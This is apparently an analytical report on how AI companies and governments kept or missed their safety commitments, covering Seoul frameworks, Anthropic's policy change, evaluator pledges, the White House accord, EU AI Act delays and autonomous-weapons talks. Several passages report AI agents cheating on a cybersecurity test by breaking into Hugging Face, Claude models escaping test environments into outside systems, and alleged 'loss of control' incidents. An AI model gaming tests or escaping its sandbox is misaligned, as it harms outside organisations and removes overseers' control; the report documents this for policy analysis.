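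In its framework, each company had to explain how it would measure its models' risks. It also had to set thresholds above which it would consider a risk intolerable, and describe how it would stay below them. If it could not keep a model's risks below the thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model, according to the law firm Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*.

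A company might, for example, set a threshold at the point where a model could substantially help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. When tests show that a new model has reached this threshold, the company must add safeguards, such as filters on the model's answers and better protection against theft. If these do not reduce the risk enough, it must keep the model off the market.

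Each company chose its own thresholds, much as countries chose their own pledges at the nuclear summits. The commitments set a deadline only for publication and assigned no outside body to check whether companies stayed below their thresholds.

At the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, four large developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Nearly six months later, three of them had still not given Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

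### Who published a framework

Four more companies joined later: Magic, Nvidia and two Chinese developers, 01.AI and Minimax. The UK government added new names to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, keeps a public list of the frameworks called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. An early 2025 version has ten finished documents and one draft, all published by the end of the Paris summit. The table combines that version with the list METR had published by December 2025.

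| Record up to December 2025 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published by the Paris summit (10) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
| Draft by the Paris summit, final version late (1) | xAI |
| Published late (1) | Nvidia |
| Published something narrower (2) | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework (6) | 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

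IBM summarised its existing practices but did not include a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's document covers only AI that runs on its own devices. Nvidia may have had very little time to meet the commitments, depending on when it agreed to them.

Some of the companies that met the Paris deadline had published safety policies before it was set. Companies began publishing such policies voluntarily in September 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic published its first version that month and OpenAI in December, so for them the Seoul commitment mostly confirmed existing practice. The deadline probably had more effect on Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft, which all published in the two weeks before the Paris summit or as it opened.

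Nine out of 16 is a poor result for a task that only requires writing and publishing a document. Governments kept a much larger share of their pledges from the first nuclear summit, probably because each government had designed its own pledges, whereas the companies at Seoul all accepted the same one. Samsung, which mostly makes devices, had less use for a framework on catastrophic risk than OpenAI. But Mistral and Zhipu develop large general-purpose models, so their failure to publish is harder to excuse.

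The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, assessed the original 16 companies just after the summit and found that most had not fulfilled every part of the commitments. It named Mistral, which had published nothing, but also Meta and xAI, which had each published something. The test was strict, because a company could fail by neglecting any one of the commitments' eight paragraphs. According to METR's summary, the Federation of American Scientists found that the early frameworks' risk thresholds were underspecified and their safeguards not cautious enough.

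A vague threshold weakens the whole framework. A company that promises to stop at "severe" risk can later decide that its new model's risk is only moderate, and outsiders will have no measurement they can use to dispute this.

### xAI's framework, from draft to final version

On 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened, Elon Musk's AI company xAI (2025) published a first draft of its framework. The draft applied only to future models "not currently in development", so it didn't cover any version of the Grok chatbot that was already in use or being built. If a draft counts, xAI met the Paris deadline. But the companies had agreed to use their frameworks to show how they were developing AI responsibly, and a framework that covers no existing model can't show that.

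xAI promised an updated version within three months, which meant by 10 May. xAI reissued the draft on 20 February with the same promise, so a generous reader could count from then and allow until 20 May. It missed both dates. The Midas Project drew attention to the first, as reported by Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*.

xAI's final version is dated 20 August 2025, 102 days after 10 May and 191 days after the Paris summit opened. Counting from the signing at Seoul, xAI took 1.7 times as long as it had promised.

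In the August document, xAI set out numerical thresholds and procedures for malicious use and loss of control, but said only that it "may utilize" them, which leaves it free not to.

xAI replaced the framework on 31 December 2025 and had revised it again by 30 June 2026, when xAI (2026) used terms from the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. The December version came one day before a California law began to require large developers to publish such frameworks. The company had taken 15 months to produce a final document under a voluntary promise, then took about four to replace it as a legal duty approached. Revising an existing document is easier than writing the first one, but the date suggests that the law mattered.

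### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

METR's list records whether a company has published a framework, not whether the company has followed it. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, well before the Seoul summit, and removed the policy's central pledge 29 months later.

Anthropic's original policy set the safeguards required at each level of AI capability. If the company could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in that case, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

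Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy took effect on 24 February 2026 without the pledge. Anthropic had hoped that the industry would come to agree on the risks, but this had not happened. It also argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", and a board member wrote in favour of more flexible responses, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

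The argument has some force. If a company stops training while its rivals continue, it loses customers and researchers, and a rival may build the dangerous model anyway. Downs and colleagues found that deep cooperation needs a credible threat to punish cheating. Anthropic made a deep pledge that its competitors had not matched, and it had no way to punish one that raced ahead.

But AI companies were already known to be competing in 2023. A pledge to pause is most valuable when competition tempts a company to continue, and an exception for that situation removes most of the pledge's value. Anthropic also decides for itself how close its competitors are. Its promise at Seoul not to develop or deploy a model with intolerable risks had no exception for competitors either. However, the Seoul commitments allowed companies to change their approach as the science developed if they explained why,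 and Anthropic did explain. The change therefore fits the procedure agreed at Seoul better than it fits the commitments' purpose.

The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the pledge with a roadmap for safety work, regular risk reports, outside review of those reports and an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Anthropic (2026) presented the revision as a way to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Anthropic had issued three more versions by the end of May.

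METR (2026) is an outside review of the section of Anthropic's February risk report in which the company argued that models automating AI research posed little danger of catastrophe. METR published two versions, the second of which took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report. This is more scrutiny than most companies accept, and it lets outsiders see how Anthropic reached its conclusions. But METR can only criticise the reasoning, whereas under the old policy work was supposed to stop if a safeguard was missing.

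### Safety in the four summit texts

Governments were losing interest in dated safety promises at about the time the company frameworks were due. The four summits produced these results:

| Summit | What the main text says about safety | New task with a date |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Safety is the main subject, including the risk of catastrophic harm | None |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Countries will cooperate on safety research and develop shared thresholds for severe risk | Company frameworks, by February 2025 |
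| Paris, February 2025 | Safety is one aim among several, alongside access to AI and its environmental cost | None |
| Delhi, February 2026 | Security matters, with voluntary measures by industry and policies that allow innovation | None reported |

At Seoul, ministers from 27 nations promised to work on shared risk thresholds, including for AI help with biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. They expected to develop proposals "over the coming months" but adopted no shared thresholds at Paris. Ten countries and the European Union issued the leaders' declaration, which the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces.

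Britain called the first meeting, at Bletchley, the AI Safety Summit. France called its own, in Paris, the AI Action Summit, and US Vice President JD Vance told delegates there that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the Paris statement. MeriTalk, an American news site on government technology, contrasts the Delhi declaration with Bletchley's heavy focus on safety and notes that the Delhi text fits the Trump administration's preference for light regulation.

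The host sets much of a summit's agenda, and France and India wanted investment and wider access to AI. The United States also changed government three weeks before Paris. These changes would have weakened the summit texts even if the public had been as worried about AI as before. They are a simpler explanation than Anthony Downs's attention cycle, although the fading of enthusiasm within 15 months of Bletchley looks like a fast version of it.

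### The safety institutes and the UN panel

Britain and the United States both set up public institutes to test frontier models around the time of the Bletchley summit. The British government committed an initial £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute. Congress gave the American institute up to $10 million for the 2024 fiscal year, which was very little for a body assessing products from some of the world's richest companies. The two sums cover different periods, but Britain started with much more.

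Leaders at Seoul affirmed in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024) that their AI safety institutes should cooperate. The institutes launched an international network in November 2024. Britain dropped "safety" from its institute's name a few days after the Paris summit, renaming it the AI Security Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in December 2025 the network's members also removed "safety" from its name.

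The new names reflect narrower mandates, but not necessarily less work on severe risks. Britain's institute stopped working on bias and free speech to concentrate on threats such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and both institutes continued to test models. A new name is also weak evidence about funding, since a government can narrow an office's mandate and still raise its budget. Comparing funding would require each institute's yearly spending, adjusted for inflation, with the cost of computing counted separately because access to a government supercomputer can be worth more than a grant.

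The UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in August 2025. The panel is too new to have a funding trend, and the useful time to check for one will be when its first members finish their terms.

### The evaluator pledges of September 2026

Interest in AI safety returned after accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had got out of test environments and into outside organisations' systems.

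On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge that day. Neither set a deadline or a budget.

Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose what access they had received. They also said evaluators should have no other significant business with the company and accept no payment that depends on their findings.

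Anthropic's first choice, the consulting firm Accenture, did not fit these conditions well. Anthropic had run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025 and said that it would pay for the work itself. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. That would be a very large increase in funding, but the companies will decide what counts as safety work and can change their plans.

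The next dispute was over publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without editorial control by the company. But as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Both companies disputed this in part. Anthropic said that evaluators it already knew had control over their own conclusions, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it removed confidential information and did not seek to approve whole reports.

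Companies have secrets to protect, and an evaluator who moves to a rival could take valuable methods along. But the details a company removes to protect its secrets may be the ones readers need to judge a risk. For example, if a company removes the number of times a model tried to escape its test environment, the evaluator can still call the result "concerning", but readers can't tell how serious it was.

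On 15 October Anthropic announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its results. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, as an evaluator. This was quick progress, a little over a month after the pledge. METR also addresses the forum's concerns about commercial ties better than Accenture does.

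OpenAI moved more slowly. In October it dismissed three employees, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. There isn't enough evidence outside the company to determine who was right, but embedded evaluation depends on staff feeling free to talk to evaluators.

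In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, the company announced agreements with four organisations:

- **Apollo Research** will send six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' controls, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- **METR** will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful results. It will also test the systems that monitor models.
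- **Transluce** will spend six weeks checking OpenAI's own tests for faults such as deception, as set out in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- **Goodfire** will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

OpenAI agreed not to ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and to let Apollo explain how any removals affect its conclusions. The rule on interviews is weaker. If an engineer tells an evaluator that a monitoring system was off for a week, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal.

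Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the pilots fall short of Altman's pledge because the evaluators do not have employee-level access. OpenAI gives them some of the resources its researchers use, depending on the assessment. He also notes that OpenAI linked the pilots to its White House commitments without mentioning the pledge of 12 September. His criticism seems right for now, though OpenAI describes this as a first phase. The evaluators' short terms are another weakness, because an evaluator who leaves after six weeks cannot check what the company does with its next model.

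Who will pay for the work is also unsettled. Anthropic has discussed pilots in which non-profits would use their own money. This protects their independence from the company but leaves the work dependent on other donors, who can lose interest, as they did in several of the mine clearance programmes.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary and adds no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The text fits on one page, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

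The companies agreed to four layers of control. They would monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for fixing any problems. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the companies as saying that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

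The accord does not provide for a common auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Each company can therefore hire its own auditor and agree with it on a test, so two companies could both report success after checking very different things. The accord also has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

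Dates followed about two months later. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced these, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
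| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have a board committee meet to review compliance |

These are short deadlines for easy tasks. A company can hire an auditor in four weeks, and OpenAI and Anthropic already had outside evaluators at work or under contract. As Downs and colleagues would point out, full compliance would show little about whether the companies had changed their behaviour. The dates are still useful for checking on Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX (which now owns xAI), because it will be easy to see which of them have no auditor in January.

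The September promises compare as follows:

| Promise | Date | Monitor | Budget in the promise | Done by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | None | Evaluators chosen by Anthropic | None | METR team at work |
| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | None | Evaluators chosen by OpenAI | None | Four pilots agreed |
| White House accord | First dates set in December | Each company's auditor and board committee | None | Implementation meeting held |

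OpenAI recorded 77 per cent more working weeks on safety and alignment (making models do what their developers intend) in September than in January. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says this growth picked up significantly after the Hugging Face incident. The 77 per cent figure is self-reported and measures effort rather than results. It is still better evidence of commitment than signing a summit pledge, because the researchers could have spent that time building products.

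Companies can revise their own frameworks or let an evaluator's contract expire, but the attention of 2026 has also brought in authorities that can act without their consent. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI developers and expects to compel testimony and documents. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

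## The EU AI Act's postponed dates

The European Union's AI Act binds companies and public bodies in all 27 member states. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were to begin in stages up to August 2027. The bans on certain practices and the rules for general-purpose models started on time. The rules for "high-risk" systems were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027. On 27 July 2026, six days before the earlier of those dates, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect and postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028.

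A state that needs more time to clear its mines has to apply for an extension and submit a plan. The EU instead changed the date in the law, so every company got extra time, whether or not it needed it.

### Old and new dates

Prighter's *Chapter 13 (Art. 102 — 113) — Final provisions* reproduces the Act's original dates, and the European Union's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the new ones. The slippage ratio here is based on the time from the Act's entry into force to the date a duty begins to apply.

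| Rules | Original date | Current date | Delay | Slippage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First eight prohibited practices | February 2025 | February 2025 | None | 1.0 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | August 2025 | None | 1.0 |
| Commission's power to fine providers of those models | August 2026 | August 2026 | None | 1.0 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 | 16 months | 1.7 |
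| High-risk AI in products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 | 12 months | 1.3 |

Providers of AI for high-risk uses originally had 24 months to prepare and now have 40, about 1.7 times as long. Providers of AI in products had 36 months and now have 48, about 1.3 times as long. These ratios are lower than those of most late treaties described earlier, but they are provisional, and this is only the Act's first extension. Cambodia's ratio for mine clearance was much lower after its first extension than it is now.

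### What counts as high-risk

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, says the Act classifies an AI system by its purpose. One annex lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including education, employment, credit, policing and border control. Another lists EU product safety laws. Under the second annex, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by those laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside safety assessment.

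Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must carry out a *conformity assessment* to show that it meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The provider of a program that sorts job applications, for example, would have to check that the training data represent the people who apply, keep records that let an inspector trace how the program reached a result, and design it so that a recruiter can overrule it. The provider must also register the system in an EU database, report serious incidents and repeat the assessment after any substantial change. For some systems, an independent body must do the assessment.

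The employer that uses the program has duties too. It must put someone in charge of overseeing the program and tell workers before using a high-risk system on them.

### Standards, authorities and guidelines that came late

The Act's requirements are general. For instance, data must be "sufficiently representative", but the Act gives no test for this. Technical standards are supposed to provide the details. A company that follows an official *harmonised standard* gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities start by assuming it has complied.

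In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards. They were due in August 2025, but the two bodies missed that deadline. It was always going to be hard to meet, because the Commission made the request more than a year before the Act was final. The Commission updated the request to match the final text only in June 2025, two months before the standards were due.

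If the standards had arrived on time, companies would have had a year to apply them. They would have to be ready by December 2026 to give companies the same amount of time before the new date.

National governments were also late. Each member state had to name its supervisory authorities and adopt its penalties by 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The amendment's recitals, the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, cite both the slow creation of these authorities and the late standards as reasons for the postponement. Without an authority, nobody can tell a company what a requirement means or take a complaint from a rejected job applicant. Naming an authority costs a rich state very little, so a delay in doing so is harder to excuse than a late technical standard.

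The Commission missed its own deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and did not publish drafts for comment until 19 May, according to a timeline by the law firm Arendt. The consultation closed on 23 July, ten days before the duties for those systems were originally due to begin.

### Lobbying and the competitiveness argument

The push to loosen EU rules began before the deadline for the standards was missed. In October 2024 EU leaders called for action on reports by Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi, two former Italian prime ministers, about the single market and Europe's competitiveness. The following month they called for a "simplification revolution" in regulation. From February 2025 the Commission proposed ten packages of amendments on subjects from farming to chemicals, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a press release from the Council,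 which represents the member states' governments. The AI amendment was part of one of these packages.

TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* cites media reports that large American and European technology firms had lobbied Brussels to ease the rules since the Act's adoption, and that Washington had raised concerns about innovation. This evidence is second-hand and does not show how much the lobbying achieved. The EU did not change the dates for the rules on general-purpose models, in which large American AI companies arguably had more at stake.

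The competitiveness agenda probably made EU governments willing to reopen the Act, while the late standards determined which part of it they postponed. Without the agenda, the Commission might have dealt with the missing standards more narrowly, for example by writing its own temporary specifications, which the Act allows.

The Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council adopted it on 29 June.

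### Could companies have met the original date?

The Commission argued that standards show companies what to do and authorities what to check, so starting without them would put the whole system at risk. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the delay was "not about backing down from the rules". According to The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, Joerg Heidrich, a German IT lawyer, agreed that the August 2026 date was practically impossible to meet.

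Suppose two companies sell similar hiring software, one in Spain and one in Poland. Without a standard for representative data, each would have to invent its own test, and the two national authorities might judge the tests differently. A large company could pay lawyers to manage that risk, but a small one might leave the market.

This is a good argument that compliance would have been expensive and uncertain, but it doesn't show that compliance was impossible. The Commission describes the standards as voluntary, so a company can meet the law's requirements by other means. The case for postponement in the recitals also rests partly on the risk of much higher costs.

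The same amendment bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. Legislators added the ban after a scandal over Grok, xAI's chatbot. A company whose system could foreseeably produce such images must have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, such as filters on users' requests and the system's output. That wording is about as vague as the high-risk requirements, but companies had no standard to follow and only about four months to comply, until 2 December 2026. Although the ban is much narrower than those requirements, it suggests that legislators will accept some legal uncertainty when the harm is obvious and the public is angry.

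Some of the postponed duties hardly depend on technical standards. For example, an employer does not need a standard to tell its staff that it is using AI to assess them. Legislators could have let such duties begin in 2026 and delayed only the technical ones, although employers would first have needed to know which of their systems were high-risk.

Civil society groups and some members of Parliament objected that the delay rewarded unpreparedness. A company that had spent money to be ready for August 2026 lost its advantage over a rival that had waited, and both now have a reason to wait next time. The objection applies even more strongly to governments, which failed to appoint authorities on time and then voted in the Council to postpone the rules those authorities were meant to enforce. Downs and colleagues' worry about extensions without a penalty fits this case well, though companies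 that prepared early will have less to do later.

Legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo criticised the amendment from the other side, arguing in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, that the changes are more cosmetic than real, and that the EU has only given itself more time. Some of the changes are more than cosmetic. For example, the amendment narrows the definition of a safety component and moves AI in machinery from the Act's direct control to separate rules. But she is right that most of the high-risk requirements are unchanged, so companies that found them too heavy in 2026 will probably say so again in 2027.

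### A fixed date or a date tied to standards

*Digital Omnibus On AI Proposal* (Borg Bugeja, 2026) describes the Commission's original proposal, under which the duties would have begun six months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and by December 2027 at the latest. For AI in products, they would have begun twelve months after confirmation, and by August 2028 at the latest. If the Commission had confirmed in January 2027 that the support was ready, the rules on hiring software would have applied from July 2027.

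Parliament and the Council fixed the start of the postponed duties at the latest possible dates. The duties can no longer start earlier, but companies know which dates to plan for. Fixed dates also remove an incentive for companies to work slowly on the standards they help write, which could have postponed their own duties.

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on a further extension, because the new dates do not depend on the standards. But the original dates did not depend on them either, and they were still postponed. The first amendment took a little over eight months from proposal to entry into force, so the Commission would probably have to propose another delay by about March 2027 for it to take effect in time. The state of the standards that winter will be a better guide to whether another delay is likely than any assurances.

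### Systems that the rules may never reach

The 16-month delay also increases the number of exempt systems, because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly.

The exemption covers a whole type and model. If a company sells one copy of a hiring program in November 2027, it can keep selling identical copies for years without a conformity assessment. Under the original timetable, it would have had to launch the program before August 2026 to qualify. Software usually changes often, so many exemptions may not last long, but a company could delay an improvement to keep its exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030, a deadline the amendment did not change.

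The slippage ratio does not measure this effect. A minefield cleared late is still cleared, but some of the systems sold during the delay may never be assessed.

Legislators could have started the duties in August 2026 and postponed only the fines. New systems would then have come under the law on time, and companies would have had longer to work out the details before risking a penalty. The EU had already done something similar for general-purpose models.

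### Why the other dates held

The first eight bans took effect in February 2025. They cover practices such as social scoring, collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet, and inferring employees' emotions at work. The bans were easy to follow because most companies had never done these things and, as Chayes and Chayes noted of treaties, refraining from an action takes little capacity.

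The bans also took effect 18 months before enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's timetable. Fines can now reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Since February 2025, companies have had to make sure that their staff understand the AI they work with. The amendment left that date unchanged but made the duty much weaker. Companies now only have to "take measures to support" that understanding, and need not guarantee any particular level of it. Because the duty took effect on time, a count of missed dates would record it as a success despite this change.

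Since 2 August 2025, the Act has required providers of general-purpose models to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. A model is presumed to belong to this group if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

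These duties had a document of their own to wait for, a *code of practice* that explains how providers can comply. It was due at the start of May 2025 and appeared in July, about two months late. The legal date stayed where it was. The late standards for high-risk systems led to a postponement, so the comparison helps to show what makes a date hold:

- **The length of the delay.** The code came out about three weeks before the duties began. The standards for high-risk systems were already almost a year late when their duties were due. If the code had been as late as the standards, the pressure to move the date would have been much greater.
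- **The number of people involved.** Only a small number of companies build the largest models, and the Commission alone supervises them. It did not have to wait for 27 governments to appoint authorities. Several of these companies had also published voluntary safety frameworks before the duties began.
- **A gradual start.** For the first year the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking these rules. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the law.

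The gradual start probably did a great deal to keep the August 2025 date in place. Companies that disliked the rules had less reason to fight the date because they faced no fines until the following year and didn't have to bring their older models into compliance until 2027. The duties still became law in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine began on schedule in August 2026, although legislators had just passed an amendment that could easily have postponed it. This partly answers the objection that the 2025 date held because so little happened on it.

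Parliament and the Council had both approved the final text by the end of June 2026, so the break-ins by AI agents that came to light in July cannot explain why that power survived.

### Who enforces the Act

The amendment added to the work of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The office now has sole responsibility for many AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI that forms part of the largest online platforms and search engines. Some of these systems need an outside assessment before they go on sale, and the Commission must take charge of those assessments too. When a national authority asks the office to act against one of these systems, the office has four months to say whether it will.

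For these systems, the office can demand documents, enter a company's premises and question its staff. If a company refuses to cooperate, the office can impose a daily penalty of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover. A company with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year, or €100 million a day, could owe up to €5 million for each day it refused. The office must send a company preliminary findings before ruling that it has broken the law, and the company has a right to see the file.

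These steps can easily make an investigation last longer than the few months since August 2026, so the number of fines is a poor measure of enforcement so far. A better early sign would be whether the office has used its powers to obtain information, particularly from the companies whose agents broke into other organisations' computers.

Under a recital in the amendment, the Commission should give the AI Office adequate money and "a sufficient number of permanent personnel" with technical expertise. The amendment sets no staffing figure, and the recital leaves the amount to the EU's budget negotiations. Recitals do not create duties of their own, so this one does not oblige the Commission to provide the staff, even though the date for the office's new work is set in law.

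The office's funding is more secure than that of the mine clearance programmes because it comes from the EU budget rather than from donors. But the EU's current long-term budget ends in December 2027, the month the first high-risk duties are now due to begin, so the office will depend on the next budget to pay for enough inspectors for those duties.

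## Talks on autonomous weapons and the 2026 target

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, although governments have discussed one at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. In November 2026 the 128 states in the talks agreed to spend two more years drafting a text, and left open whether it would be binding. This case has no slippage ratio because the 2026 date was only a negotiating deadline, whereas the duties the EU postponed were already law.

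### Weapons that choose their targets

Once activated, a lethal autonomous weapon system selects a target and attacks without anyone approving the strike. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), it relies on its sensors and on a target description that people set beforehand, so the operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. For example, a drone might circle an area and dive at anything emitting the radar signal of an air-defence battery. A drone whose pilot watches a video feed and decides when to fire is not autonomous in this sense. Some autonomous weapons use no AI.

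Accounts differ on whether armies already use autonomous weapons. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that people still remotely control the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) cites activists who say that drones have struck independently in a few cases.

The Red Cross doubts that such a weapon could tell soldiers who are still fighting from those the laws of war protect because they are wounded or surrendering. Russia replies that these weapons could reduce the harm of war and that existing law covers them. Both sides agree that the laws of war apply, but they disagree about whether those laws are enough.

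### A convention that any member can block

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. The convention is a framework, and the rules are in separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary devices and blinding lasers. Each state chooses which protocols to join.

The parties decide by consensus, so a proposal fails if a single state objects. A country can therefore block a protocol even though it would be free not to join. It may still want to block it, because a ban can embarrass states that stay outside it.

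The parties did reach consensus on a ban in 1995, when they outlawed blinding lasers, which no army yet depended on. In 2003 they added a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions, but it did not restrict which weapons armies could use. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays the Guardian, slightly overstates the case when it says the convention has produced no new weapons law in the 30 years since the laser ban.

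### From 2014 to the experts' text

Experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and the parties then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The Seattle Times' *Killer robots aren’t science fiction; a push to ban them is growing* reports that by the review conference of December 2021, a majority of the parties wanted curbs for the first time. The United States and Russia opposed them, and the conference let the experts continue with "no concrete goal", according to Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021).

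States spent some of the talks debating whether to keep the word "lethal" in the name of the weapons. China, India, Israel, Russia, the United States and others insisted on keeping it. Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and others wanted it removed, partly because the laws of war do not classify weapons by how deadly they are. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes this as a decade of walking in circles.

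In October 2023 Guterres and the president of the Red Cross jointly called for a binding treaty by 2026. The states never adopted that deadline for a treaty. In November 2023 they gave the group of experts a narrower task, to agree on "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group was to finish by the end of 2026, and "preferably" by the end of 2025, according to the Netherlands' Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament.

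Reports also differ on what Guterres wanted by 2026. The Los Angeles Times says he wanted negotiations to start. But Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) says he called for the treaty to be concluded by then, and his disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, has said the same. A process that begins in 2026 would nearly meet the first target but is at least two years late for the second.

The experts finished on 4 September 2026, ten weeks before the review conference. They had met formally for only 30 days in three years, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an unofficial transcript. Their text characterises the weapons, calls for human judgement and control, and sets out ways to reduce risks and hold people responsible.

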